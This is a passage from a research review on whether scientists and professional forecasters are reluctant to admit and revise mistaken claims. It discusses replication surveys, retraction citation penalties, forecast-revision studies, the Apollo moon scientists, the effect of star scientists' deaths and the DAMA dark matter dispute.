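So X gained as much credit for ability by publishing a failure as by being proved right, and more credit for ethics. When someone else failed to repeat the result, X's ratings fell, particularly if X criticised the new study. But they rose above the baseline if X agreed that the result might be wrong or ran a follow-up study to find out why the results differed. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites the same survey as a sign that scientists' worries may be well founded. The survey supports both views,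 since a failed replication can damage a scientist's reputation but responding well can more than repair it.

A smaller sample of 313 psychology researchers gave similar ratings, but they doubted that their profession rewards such behaviour. Ebersole and colleagues asked them to compare a scientist whose results are boring but certain with one whose results are exciting but uncertain. They mostly thought the scientist with certain results was better and more ethical, but expected the one with exciting results to get and keep a job more easily. A scientist who believes this could expect colleagues to admire an admission of error and still worry about losing an exciting result.

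When a journal retracts a paper, other scientists may trust the author's earlier work less and cite it less. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared such work with closely matched papers by other authors, and found that a retraction reduced its citations by an average of 6.9% a year. It found no such drop when the authors had reported the error themselves. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) put the average drop at about 10%, and found that it was larger for eminent scientists than for others after misconduct, but not after honest mistakes.

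Like the surveys, these studies suggest that scientists distinguish between an error and dishonesty about it. They do not prove that reporting an error protects its author, because the scientists who come forward may already have had better reputations, or their mistakes may have been more innocent. An author whose other work keeps its citations still loses the retracted paper.

### Doubts that stay private

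Many scientists lose confidence in one of their own findings without saying so publicly. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which surveyed 316 researchers anonymously. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14% were unsure. The loss of confidence was on the public record in only 17% of the cases, usually in a later paper, a talk or a social media post that readers of the original article might never see.

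Researchers who had kept quiet about losing confidence in a finding could give several reasons. The most common was that they were not sure enough (68%), followed by the finding having attracted little attention (46%) and concern for co-authors' feelings (33%). Only 24% said they worried about how others would see the loss of confidence, so fear for one's reputation may explain less of the silence than expected. But these researchers had been sure enough of the finding to publish it, and some may have cited uncertainty because it is more respectable to admit than fear.

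Survey respondents often had to admit something more embarrassing than bad luck. In 52% of cases, they had lost confidence mainly because of a questionable research practice, such as running many analyses and reporting only those that worked. The survey sample was not representative, so the figure is rough.

The project also invited psychologists to publish signed statements about findings they no longer trusted because of their own mistakes. It received 13, although 38 researchers in the survey, about 12%, had a case that would have qualified. Simine Vazire wrote that she had cherry-picked the most striking results for a paper with 740 citations. Julia Strand had found that a timing error in a computer program produced the effect she reported. The journal left her original article in place, with a link to a corrected one.

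Public comment on the project was overwhelmingly positive. But the 15 researchers who signed the statements were probably among those with the least to fear. They also admitted error as a group and got a publication for it. A scientist who withdraws a finding alone may be received less warmly.

### Public trust in scientists who correct themselves

People outside science also seem to tolerate admissions of error. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, showed German speakers an interview with an invented psychologist, Dr Romberg. In one version he volunteered that an old study of his had weaknesses and that its results were "probably not quite right", while in the other he said it had no weaknesses. In the first experiment (final sample 337), participants rated the self-critical Romberg about 0.3 points higher for integrity and benevolence on a 6-point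 scale. His admission had no significant effect on how expert he seemed or how credible they expected his future research to be.

A second experiment suggested that participants were mostly penalizing the denial rather than rewarding the admission. Whether Romberg agreed to reforms, such as making his data public, had a larger effect. Participants rated his expertise nearly a point lower when he refused than when he agreed to adopt some or many of them. Forecasters who admit a miss might likewise benefit from explaining what they will change in the next forecast.

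Altenmüller and colleagues excluded 105 people who had misunderstood whether Romberg criticised his study or supported the reforms. The results therefore describe attentive readers, while someone who skims a newspaper may remember only that a scientist got something wrong. Altenmüller and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a science blogger admitted overstating what some research showed, and readers thought the blogger more honest but less expert for it. Clients who pay for expertise might care more that someone seems less expert than that they seem more honest.

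### When the fear is justified

Most of these experiments compare admitting an error with denying it, in front of an audience that already knows about the contrary evidence. Researchers who find a flaw in their own work can also say nothing. The adults Ebersole and colleagues surveyed penalised X for dismissing a failed attempt to repeat the result, but they knew about the attempt only because the survey told them, whereas a real scientist's colleagues might never find out.

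Hiding an error is better for a person's reputation than admitting it if the chance of exposure, multiplied by the damage exposure would do, is smaller than the damage from admitting the error now. If exposure would be five times as damaging as an admission, someone who cares only about reputation would keep quiet whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. The fear of admitting error is therefore easiest to justify when nobody else is likely to notice the error. It is harder to justify for an economist who predicted a recession by a specific date and was visibly wrong, because people will judge a denial too.

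The economist's difficulty comes earlier, when the forecast still has months to run and clients disagree about what the latest figures mean. Clients who think the figures are weak evidence may see a revision as the kind of change of opinion that observers marked down in the capital punishment experiment. Some audiences also want confidence more than accuracy. John and colleagues mention John Kerry, whose change of position on the Iraq War arguably lost him the 2004 American presidential election. They contrast him with Anthony Kennedy, a Supreme Court judge whom many people praised for changing his views. The comparison is only suggestive, because Kerry had an opponent with every reason to attack him, while Kennedy had a job for life.

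Admitting error is also likely to do more harm to people whose careers rest on one claim. Observers in these experiments judged a 5% mistake in a business plan, or a single finding by a scientist they knew little else about. A researcher may have built a laboratory, a popular book and a series of grants on one effect, and colleagues who admire the admission will not necessarily fund the next project. Co-authors and former students whose work depends on the same effect may also suffer, even though they didn't choose to admit anything. To measure these losses, researchers would need to track the income, funding and jobs of people who gave up a central claim, and compare them with those of similar people who kept defending one.

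## How quickly professional forecasters revise

Many professional forecasters publish a new forecast of the same event every month or quarter until the outcome is known. An economist might forecast this year's inflation each month from January to December. Each change from one forecast to the next is called a forecast revision. Long series of revisions let researchers look for slow updating without knowing what any forecaster privately believed or how strong the news was.

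### When one revision predicts the next

Suppose an economist cuts a recession forecast from 80% to 70%, and usually follows a ten-point cut with a further five-point cut a month later. The economist could have noticed this habit and should have gone straight to 65%. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this reasoning into a test. If forecasts already use all available information, only new information can change them, so past revisions should not predict later ones.

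The size of the correlation has a simple interpretation. Suppose a forecaster always leaves a share *s* of the gap between the old forecast and what the evidence now supports:

new forecast = *s* × old forecast + (1 − *s*) × what the evidence supports

Subtracting the same equation for the month before gives

revision = *s* × previous revision + (1 − *s*) × effect of new evidence

The last term is unpredictable, so regressing each revision on the previous one estimates *s*. A slope of 0.3 means the forecaster leaves 30% of each gap for later revisions. The slope is the same whether the forecaster is slow to change their private belief or only their public report.

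Nordhaus applied tests of this kind to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of the 51 tests, revisions were positively correlated. The earlier *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) found that forecasters processed news slowly, in a pattern that fits a dislike of large, rapid changes. It used about 1,200 forecast adjustments from 1978 to 1982, but they came from only four major forecasters and the consensus forecast, over a few years of unusually high inflation.

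Müller and Kirchgässner (2006), in *Are forecasters reluctant to revise their predictions?*, tested more directly whether forecasters are reluctant to admit mistakes. They reasoned that a reluctant forecaster will revise too little, so the new forecast will be biased towards the old one. They found some evidence of this bias in 35 years of joint forecasts by Germany's main economic research institutes. But the institutes have to agree on a joint forecast, and compromise among them can slow revision even if nobody minds having been wrong.

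A run of small cuts by one forecaster is much weaker evidence of slow updating than a correlation across many forecasts. Suppose a war has a 50% chance of starting within a year, and the chance of it starting is the same each month if it hasn't already started. After one quiet month, the correct forecast for the rest of the year is 47%, and after six it is 29%. A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule will therefore probably lower the number month after month, and can say so in advance. This is consistent with the rule because each month there is also a 5.6% chance that the war starts and the forecast jumps to 100%. At the outset, the average of next month's possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is still 50%. If a critic looks only at wars that never started, good forecasts will appear slow to update.

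### When a revision predicts the error

Another test compares revisions with the eventual outcome. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used a regression of this form:

outcome − new forecast = *a* + *b* × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise

A positive *b* means that the forecast moved too little, because outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, and a negative *b* means that it moved too far. With a *b* of 0.5, raising an inflation forecast by 0.4 points would leave it 0.2 points too low on average. In the earlier equation, a forecaster who leaves a share *s* of each gap unclosed produces a *b* of *s*/(1 − *s*), so a *b* of 0.5 corresponds to leaving a third of the gap.

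Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread signs that professional forecasters and others, in the United States and elsewhere, adjust their forecasts slowly. They interpret a positive *b* in average forecasts as a sign that people have limited information, and it can arise even when everyone uses the information they have well.

To see why, suppose that a hundred economists expect inflation of 2% when it is heading for 3%. Each receives a different noisy signal that is as reliable as the starting estimate, so each correctly moves their forecast halfway towards their signal. The noise cancels out across the group, and the average forecast rises to 2.5%. It has risen by half a point and is still half a point too low, which gives a *b* of 1. Yet no individual has made a mistake, and the average is slow only because no economist saw the other 99 signals. Individual revisions do not predict individual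 errors, because the economists who raised their forecasts most tended to have signals that were too high, and those who raised them least tended to have signals that were too low.

Bordalo, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2020) ran the regression on individual forecasters and found that they over-reacted to news in most of the series studied, although the averages of the same forecasts under-reacted. They attributed the over-reaction to people giving recent information too much weight. Economists linked to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago also found over-reaction in professionals' long-run inflation forecasts, according to Central Banking's *Professional long-run inflation forecasts are flawed*. Attachment should make individuals slow to revise, which can't be checked from averages alone, so these individual-level findings are evidence against the idea that forecasters generally cling to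 their old numbers.

Both signs of *b* also depend on pooling decades of forecasts. Forecasters who had learned to forecast when inflation was low might raise their forecasts repeatedly in the 1970s and still be too low, because they could not yet know how much the economy had changed. Pooling those years with calmer ones could make it look as if forecasters always under-react. *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026) reports that when Stillwagon allowed the relationship in American data to change at certain dates, the regression's conclusions reversed. It also describes a study of the European Central Bank's inflation forecasts that found bias mainly when inflation was above 1.8%.

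### How much a forecast should move

For forecasts of a yes-or-no event, researchers can also check whether the total movement was about right. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the stated probability, and movement as the squared change in *p*. Uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) showed that for someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

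The invented economist with the 80% recession forecast has a 24% chance of seeing strong jobs and output figures and a 76% chance of seeing weak ones. The table uses this example to compare giving the figures their full weight with giving them a weight of 0.26.

| | Forecast after strong figures | Forecast after weak figures | Expected movement | Expected reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
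| Full weight | 33% | 95% | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Weight of 0.26 | 70% | 86% | 0.005 | 0.015 |

The slow economist's forecasts become more certain on average, but they move only a third as much as that gain in certainty requires. A researcher could detect this shortfall from a large collection of forecasts without knowing the likelihood ratio of any piece of news.

The test can miss mistakes that offset each other. A forecaster who moves up and down five points a week for no reason adds movement without reducing uncertainty. If the same person also gives real news too little weight, the two errors may cancel and the total may look normal.

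### Forecasts that stand still

The averages and regressions don't show how forecasters behave from month to month. In *Lumpy forecasts*, Baley and Turen (2024) studied forecasts of annual US inflation that about 100 professionals a year gave to the financial data company Bloomberg from 2010 to 2019. They worked for banks, other financial institutions, consulting firms and universities. Their forecasts carried their names, and Bloomberg terminal users could see each forecaster's latest number, when it last changed, and the average forecast.

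In a typical month, only 43% of these forecasters changed their forecast, although the government had published new inflation data. The average change was a quarter of a percentage point. Forecasters revised less often as the end of the year approached. In an earlier draft by Baley and Turen, the chance of a revision was about 50% just after the previous revision and fell below 30% once a forecast had stood for six months.

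This behaviour could make the average forecast adjust slowly even if everyone who revised did so fully. If the 57% who did not revise each month were a random selection, the average would close 43% of the gap, which gives a *b* of about 1.3. The true effect is probably smaller, because forecasters were more likely to revise when their number was far from the consensus.

To explain these patterns, Baley and Turen built a model in which forecasters update their beliefs by Bayes' rule but do not always publish the result. Each month they lose

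(forecast − outcome)² + *r* × (forecast − consensus)² + *κ* if they change the forecast

where *r* measures how much they want to be near the consensus and *κ* is a fixed cost of revising. The earlier draft put *r* at 0.263 and *κ* at 0.083. Ignoring the consensus and any later news, a forecaster with one month left would then put up with a published number 0.29 points away from their own belief. With twelve months left, the limit would be only 0.08 points, because the outdated number would count against them every month. So forecasters can reasonably revise less near the end of the year, when a correction has less time to pay off.

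The fixed cost could be reluctance to look inconsistent, but Baley and Turen also suggest the effort of processing information or the disadvantage of revealing private information. They found that forecasters often revised their long-term forecasts but not their short-term ones. This is some evidence against pure inattention, because someone who has just revised one forecast has presumably read the news. News about later inflation usually matters for this year's too, because inflation tends to persist.

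A more innocent explanation for the unchanged short-term forecasts is that most of the monthly figures are already known late in the year. Annual inflation is roughly the average of twelve monthly year-on-year rates. If news in October raises the expected rates for November and December by half a point, the figure for the year rises by only 0.08 points. Forecasters report to one decimal place, so rounding would hide some revisions of that size. This could explain some of the unchanged forecasts near the end of the year, but not those in the spring.

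The differences between employers are also hard to explain by reputation alone. In the earlier draft, consulting firms revised in 47% of months and universities in 34%, so the model assigned universities the highest penalty for revising. Consultants' clients might object to a change of mind, but they also expect up-to-date numbers. Academics may revise less often because a monthly inflation forecast is a low priority for them.

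The Bloomberg forecasts also lack the correlation that Nordhaus found. The correlation between a forecaster's consecutive revisions was −0.04, or −0.11 when both were actual changes. The difference may depend on which changes forecasters are reluctant to make. If a large change is more embarrassing than a small one, they will move part of the way each month, and each revision will predict the next. If they are equally reluctant to make any change, whatever its size, they will wait and then move most of the way at once. Someone attached to a forecast might do either, so even a correlation of zero doesn't rule out attachment.

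The model can also produce apparent over-reaction. Baley and Turen simulated its forecasters, who all follow Bayes' rule, and ran a version of the regression that also included the consensus. They got the same negative coefficient on revisions as in the real data. A large published revision can contain several months of news that the forecaster had already absorbed privately. Bordalo and colleagues may still be right that beliefs over-react, but the over-reaction looks larger in published forecasts than it is.

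### When small steps are good judgement

Tournament forecasters have less reason to worry about clients. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast world events from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The main sample was 515 people who worked alone and could change their probabilities at any time. The average participant made two forecasts per question and changed the probability by 20 percentage points at each update.

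The researchers measured each person's updating habits on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome. It runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for certainty in the wrong answer, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.5. The table shows average scores for four groups, formed by splitting the forecasters at the median of each habit.

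| | Small updates | Large updates |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent updates | 0.292 | 0.374 |
| Infrequent updates | 0.394 | 0.432 |

Updating often and updating in small steps seem to help for different reasons. People who updated often were no more accurate than others at first but improved as a question went on. They also logged in more and clicked on more news links. People who made small updates had more accurate first forecasts, so they had less to correct. They scored higher on tests of abstract reasoning but did not follow the news more closely than people who made large updates.

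Randomly chosen participants received about an hour of training in probability, which included advice to start from how often similar events had happened. Their updates were 12% smaller on average, and they were more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues estimated that smaller updates accounted for 29% of the training's effect on accuracy. But the training did not tell people to move in small steps. A better starting forecast would both raise accuracy and shrink the updates, so the 29% doesn't show that small steps themselves cause accuracy.

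Most of these forecasters updated their forecasts slightly too little. The researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts as if their updates had been up to 30% larger or smaller, and scored the last forecast on each question. Larger updates would have improved the scores of 65% of participants, and smaller ones would have helped 25%. Making everyone's updates 20% to 30% larger improved the average score by only 0.3%, while shrinking them made scores up to 4% worse. An economist who copied the best forecasters' small updates without their good starting forecasts would therefore do worse.

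By Augenblick and Rabin's measure, however, forecasts in the same data moved too much on average, and only people who made small updates moved theirs by about the right amount. Both results can be true if people responded too little to useful news and also changed their forecasts in response to noise. Telling them to update more, or to update less, would fix one of these mistakes and worsen the other.

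Participants who re-entered the same forecast were somewhat less accurate, after allowing for the size and frequency of their updates. This could be a mild sign of attachment, or they might have checked the news and found nothing relevant. The tournament also gave them little reason to become attached to their forecasts. They earned gift certificates for taking part regardless of accuracy, the proper scoring rule rewarded honest updates, and most were Americans answering questions about other countries. The top fifty in each group did appear on a leaderboard, but few clients or journalists would have expected them to stick to last month's forecast.

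### When small steps save face

A forecaster who has fully updated may still revise their public forecast gradually. *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating* (Christiano, 2018) gives the example of Bob, who says in January that there is a 75% chance of a recession that summer but by February privately believes 50%. Alice says 50%. If Bob sticks to 75%, he has an even chance of looking smarter than Alice once the outcome is known. If he drops to 50%, he gets no credit for his first forecast even if the recession comes. If people will judge him on both months, he may do best by announcing something in between, such as 70%.

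Bob's next moves are predictable, even though a careful forecaster might also move from 75% to 70%. If he closes a fifth of the gap to his private belief each month and learns nothing new, he will say 66% in March and 63% in April. Nordhaus's test would detect this habit over many forecasts. Readers who knew about it could also work out his private belief, which must be 50% if a five-point cut closed a fifth of the gap. They could not do this with a good forecaster's small steps, because the last step does not help predict the average size or direction of the next.

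Bob could do more damage by holding at 75% until the last moment he can defend it, because readers would not have a small first cut to warn them. Punishing slow updates therefore requires care. Christiano warns that forecasters may respond by not updating at all, and that sluggishness is hard to recognise in any single case. Asking forecasters for reasons may work better, because one important figure could justify a 25-point cut by Bob but would make a five-point cut look odd.

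Hurricane forecasters openly revise their forecasts in small steps for the public's sake. The US National Hurricane Center normally issues a new track forecast every six hours. Its forecasters usually change the track gradually, because a large shift followed by a return to the old track, which they call the windshield-wiper effect, would damage their credibility. The forecaster on duty has often taken over from a colleague, so personal attachment to the old track is unlikely to be the main reason for the gradual changes.

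Some of this damping can improve accuracy. Suppose the old track has a typical error of 60 miles at the coast and a new computer run has a typical error of 50. If the errors are independent, the best estimate lies 59% of the way from the old track to the new one. But successive runs share data and methods, so their errors tend to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the best estimate lies 92% of the way to the new track. In that case, forecasters who move only halfway make the forecast more stable but less accurate.

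Whether residents benefit from that trade-off depends on how they respond to the forecast. A family that packs, unpacks and packs again may ignore the next warning, so it helps to avoid a forecast change that would soon have been reversed. But when the storm has turned, damping delays the warning for towns on its new path. A late evacuation can do far more harm than an unnecessary one, which is a reason to damp less close to landfall. Forecasters could also keep the official track steady and warn people on the newly threatened coast in the written discussion that accompanies each forecast.

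### Named and anonymous forecasters

If fear of looking inconsistent slows forecasters down, they should revise faster when nobody can connect them with their old numbers. The Bloomberg survey names its forecasters, while the American and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters, run by central banks, publish individual answers without names. Fuhrer (2018), in *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, studied individual answers to both of these central bank surveys and to the University of Michigan's survey of consumers, and found that respondents in all three significantly under-reacted to new information. Consumers answering a confidential survey have no professional reputation to protect, so slow revision can occur without that motive.

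Comparing these surveys is a poor substitute for asking the same people to forecast with and without their names attached. The surveys cover different forecasts and periods, and Fuhrer's tests differ from those that found over-reaction among individual professionals. Anonymity may also change less than it seems to, because a bank economist may answer an anonymous survey with the number the bank has already published, which was subject to reputational pressure. The comparison gives no sign that being named makes forecasters revise more slowly, but it could easily miss an effect.

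In 1996, Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann tried to determine whether reputation or psychology explained biases in professional forecasts. In the reputational models they tested, less able forecasters imitate the revisions of able ones. If able forecasters make small revisions, for instance, imitators should shrink their own. But in forecasts of American interest rates, the biases resembled the habits of the less accurate forecasters, the opposite of what the models predicted. Ehrbeck and Waldmann concluded that psychological explanations fitted better. This counts against imitation as the main cause of the biases they found, but attachment is only one possible psychological explanation, and overconfidence is another.

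Attachment is therefore a weak explanation for why average forecasts change slowly. Averaging would make them slow to change even if every forecaster were honest and followed Bayes' rule, and they would be slower still if forecasters did not bother to revise in some months. Attachment is more plausible when a forecaster has evidently read the news but the published number lags behind it, as when someone revises a long-term forecast but not the short-term one. Even then, the forecaster may only want to spare clients frequent small changes.

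## How scientists respond when results go against them

Economic forecasters replace their numbers every few months, but a scientist may defend one hypothesis for decades and train others to work on it. Researchers have studied how scientists react to contrary results by asking those scientists' colleagues, recording the scientists' beliefs before and after new evidence, and watching what happens to a field when its leader dies.

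### The Apollo moon scientists

Before astronauts brought back the first moon rocks in July 1969, several scientists were known for particular theories about the moon's origin and properties. Ian Mitroff, of the University of Pittsburgh's business school, wanted to know whether they would give up these theories. He interviewed more than 40 Apollo scientists four times each over three years, as he describes in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*. The first interviews took place after Apollo 11 returned, so he had to rely on the scientists' reputations to judge what they had believed beforehand.

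Mitroff asked which scientists were most committed to their pet hypotheses and least likely to change their minds because of the Apollo data. The same three names came up repeatedly. Over the next three years, colleagues saw virtually no change in these scientists' positions on the hypotheses they were known for.

The colleagues most often named the same three as the outstanding scientists of the programme, and rated them as brilliant, creative and aggressive as well as biased. They rated two of the three as moderately rigid, but rated a careful experimenter whom they considered typical of the programme about the same. They rated themselves as flexible and fairly impartial. Scientists who seem stubborn to their colleagues may therefore not think of themselves as stubborn.

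The finding that the three did not change their views is somewhat circular, because the people who judged this had already identified them as unlikely to change. It also covers only their public positions. One scientist told Mitroff, "The statements you make in public are actually stronger than you believe in," and explained that nobody listens to neutral ones. Someone who talks like this could lose a good deal of private confidence without colleagues noticing. The rocks also did not settle how the moon formed. The theory that most scientists now accept, in which a large body struck the early Earth, became popular only in the 1980s, so the three had less reason to change their views on that question than one might expect from such dramatic missions.

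Almost all the scientists in *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974) laughed at the idea of the dispassionate observer. Many thought commitment was useful because it gave people the energy to do difficult work and ensured that somebody argued each side. The paper develops this into a theory that science has two conflicting sets of norms, one impersonal and one personal. Philosophers have also defended some kinds of persistence. But one of the scientists described subconsciously giving less priority to data that goes against you, which is harder to defend and close to a definition of attachment.

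### Psychologists and failed replications

A better test is to ask scientists for their beliefs before and after the evidence arrives. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) reports such a test with 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students to professors. Each read descriptions of three published findings that large groups of laboratories had set out to repeat. They estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, meaning a true difference of more than 0.1 standard deviations between the groups in the study. Between a year and 18 months later, they read the results of the replications and answered again.

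McDiarmid used each person's first answers to calculate what that person should believe after the replication. Suppose a psychologist's best guess is an effect of 0.25, with an 85% chance that it exceeds 0.1. If this uncertainty follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 0.145. The replication then finds an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. Bayes' rule averages the two estimates, weighting each by one over its variance, so the more precise replication counts for about eight times as much. The new best guess is 0.07, and the probability that the effect exceeds 0.1 falls from 85% to 27%.

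A randomly chosen group of the psychologists also said in advance how they would respond to possible results. The table shows the average probability that an effect was more than trivial.

| | Before the replication | Predicted in advance | After the replication | Bayesian standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence should fall | 63% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| Confidence should rise | 68% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

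The psychologists revised their beliefs at least as much as they had said they would. They made about 60% of the revision that Bayes' rule required when a replication went badly, and about 40% when it went well. Tetlock's hedgehogs did the opposite, updating much more fully when they were right than when they were wrong. Attachment to the original findings should have produced a pattern like the hedgehogs', so the psychologists' shortfall looks more like general under-reaction, perhaps with some distrust of all psychological findings.

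The Bayesian standard is also demanding, because it assumes that people fully trust the replication. Someone who starts at 63% should end at 28% if, after seeing the result, they think there is a 40% chance that the replication was too flawed to be informative. That seems like a lot of doubt about a large study by many laboratories. When McDiarmid looked only at cases in which the psychologist had rated the replication as high-quality and very similar to the original, the average after bad news was 17%, while the standard was 4%. Distrust of the replication therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

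Personal investment made little difference. The psychologists had rated, on a five-point scale, how much they wanted future research to support each finding. Those who were more invested lowered their confidence further after bad news, mainly because they had started out more confident. Among people who started at the same level, each extra point of investment went with a final probability about two percentage points higher. Someone who strongly wanted the finding to hold up would end about four percentage points above someone who didn't care, a small difference compared with the average shortfall of 23 points. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility updated slightly more. Psychologists showed little sign of becoming more critical of a replication's methods after seeing an unwelcome result.

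I think this is good evidence that psychologists will lose confidence in someone else's finding. But hardly any of the 1,096 participants could have been judging their own work, since the replications covered only a couple of dozen findings. Their answers were confidential, and they received the same gift cards whatever they said. About 30% of those who completed the first questionnaire did not complete the second, and those who returned may have been unusually interested in replication. Researchers who had published the original findings under their own names might have reacted quite differently.

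### Does age make scientists resist?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are convinced. If he was right, older scientists should be slower to accept new theories.

In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested whether age affected British scientists' acceptance of evolution after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The scientists who rejected evolution were about ten years older on average than those who accepted it. However, according to Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, a study of 78 scientists' written opinions from 1859 to 1869 showed that age had no influence on acceptance.

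These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the scientists who accepted evolution and those who held out could differ by ten years in average age even if age was only weakly related to acceptance. If a quarter of the scientists held out and the standard deviation of age across the whole group was 14 years, age would account for only about a tenth of the variation in who accepted evolution, and many old scientists would have accepted it while many young ones refused.

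Evidence from other fields is mixed. Hektoen International also mentions a study in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the continents move, sooner than younger ones did. In biomedicine, *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas in their papers. Teams with a young first author and an experienced last author were the most likely to do so, which is evidence against the idea that senior scientists generally stifle novelty. Scientists can also try out an idea without believing it, and a young researcher with no established programme has less to lose if the idea turns out to be wrong.

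Age is a poor measure of attachment. In 1859, a naturalist of 35 who had just published a book arguing that species never change had much more to defend than one of 65 who had never written about the origin of species. A better test of Planck's idea would compare scientists of the same age who had and had not taken a public position.

### When a star scientist dies

Another way to test Planck's claim is to look at what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies early. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. They compared the 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with similar subfields whose eminent scientists had lived. If the number of papers in both groups grew at the same rate before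 the death and at different rates afterwards, the death is a plausible cause of the difference.

After a star died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The increase among non-collaborators was largest for papers that ended up in the most cited 1%, which rose by 38%, while the number in the least cited half hardly changed. Most of the additional authors came from outside the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. Papers that did not cite the star increased about twice as much as papers that did.

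These numbers loosely fit Planck's remark, but nobody measured what the stars believed. The newcomers did not necessarily contradict the stars' theories either. Azoulay and colleagues found no radical break when they measured whether the new papers displaced earlier work. A star willing to update could still have kept outsiders away, because they might have expected the star's group to reach the best problems first or feared being compared with it. Entry did rise more after the deaths of more eminent stars, by about 13% where the star had more citations than the median and by 4% where the star had fewer.

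The stars were rarely able to block newcomers directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on panels that assess grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Their former co-authors may have mattered more. The table shows how much the number of papers by non-collaborators rose after the deaths of the more eminent stars, by how much influence the surviving co-authors had. The number of editorials the co-authors had written is a stand-in for editing a journal.

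| Co-authors' influence measured by | Less influence | More influence |
|---|---|---|
| Editorials written | +16% | +9% |
| Membership of NIH grant panels | +14% | −8% |
| Share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

All three comparisons suggest that well-placed colleagues can limit entry by outsiders, but only the difference for grant panels is larger than the uncertainty in the estimates, and only narrowly. The comparisons are also correlational, so subfields with well-connected researchers may have been less attractive to outsiders for some other reason, such as having fewer easy problems left.

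The deaths are therefore evidence about gatekeeping at least as much as about personal refusal to update. Others can ignore a scientist who won't change their mind but controls nothing, but if that scientist's former students review the grants and papers, a newcomer may have to persuade people who have always had a stake in the answer. It is also unclear how much science as a whole gains when newcomers enter the subfield, because they did not publish more in total. They moved from other subfields, where they would have written different papers.

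### Grants, students and laboratories

The stars in this study had received an average of about $16.6 million each in NIH grants. Funding on this scale pays for equipment, staff and students. Many of these people work on questions that make sense only if some central claim is true, such as how a reported effect works.

A hypothetical laboratory has a five-year grant to find the mechanism behind an effect its director discovered. After two years, a large replication fails, and the director's confidence that the effect is real falls from 80% to 30%. The director could spend the remaining money checking whether the effect exists. But two students need results for their theses, the funder approved a different plan, and the application for the next grant is due in a year. Continuing with the approved plan for now would keep everyone employed and might still produce a discovery. The laboratory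 would then keep publishing papers that assume the effect is real, even though its director has updated correctly. The director's reasons would include obligations to other people as well as the damage to reputation from admitting error.

The same dependence can also make the laboratory's members slower to change their minds privately. They work daily with evidence collected on the assumption that the effect is real, and they discuss contrary results mostly with each other. The moon scientists Mitroff studied told him that theories belonged to particular people, so refuting a theory also discredited the person associated with it. Students and co-authors may be partly associated with a theory too, even if they did not propose it.

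A scientist's attachment to a claim can also keep others from updating if that scientist edits a journal. An editor who is 90% sure of a claim will reasonably want strong evidence before publishing a paper against it. But if attachment has made the editor too confident, the editor will reject some papers that should have been accepted. Other scientists will then see less contrary evidence than exists, and may remain too confident even if they have nothing at stake and respond correctly to everything they read.

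### The DAMA dark matter signal

One of the longest disputes over a result in physics is about dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. If it consists of particles filling our galaxy, a steady stream of them should pass through the Earth as the Sun moves through the galaxy. The Earth's motion around the Sun adds to the Sun's speed in early June and subtracts from it in December, so a detector should record slightly more collisions in summer than in winter.

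A group called DAMA reported a yearly cycle of this kind in 1997. Its detector, made of sodium iodide crystals that give off light when a particle strikes them, lay deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. A larger version, DAMA/LIBRA, ran from 2003 to 2024. The cycle kept appearing with the right period and peaked at about the right time of year. It appeared only when a single crystal fired, as expected of particles that hardly ever interact. *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors* (Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa, 2026) reports that the cycle's statistical significance has reached 13.7 sigma, so chance is not a serious explanation. The DAMA group concluded that it had detected dark matter.

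No other experiment has seen the signal. Liquid xenon detectors, now more than ten million times as sensitive as DAMA's to the standard kind of dark matter particle, have found nothing. DAMA's researchers could reply that comparing results from different materials requires assumptions about how dark matter behaves. For example, a particle might interact more readily with the sodium or iodine in DAMA's detectors than with xenon.

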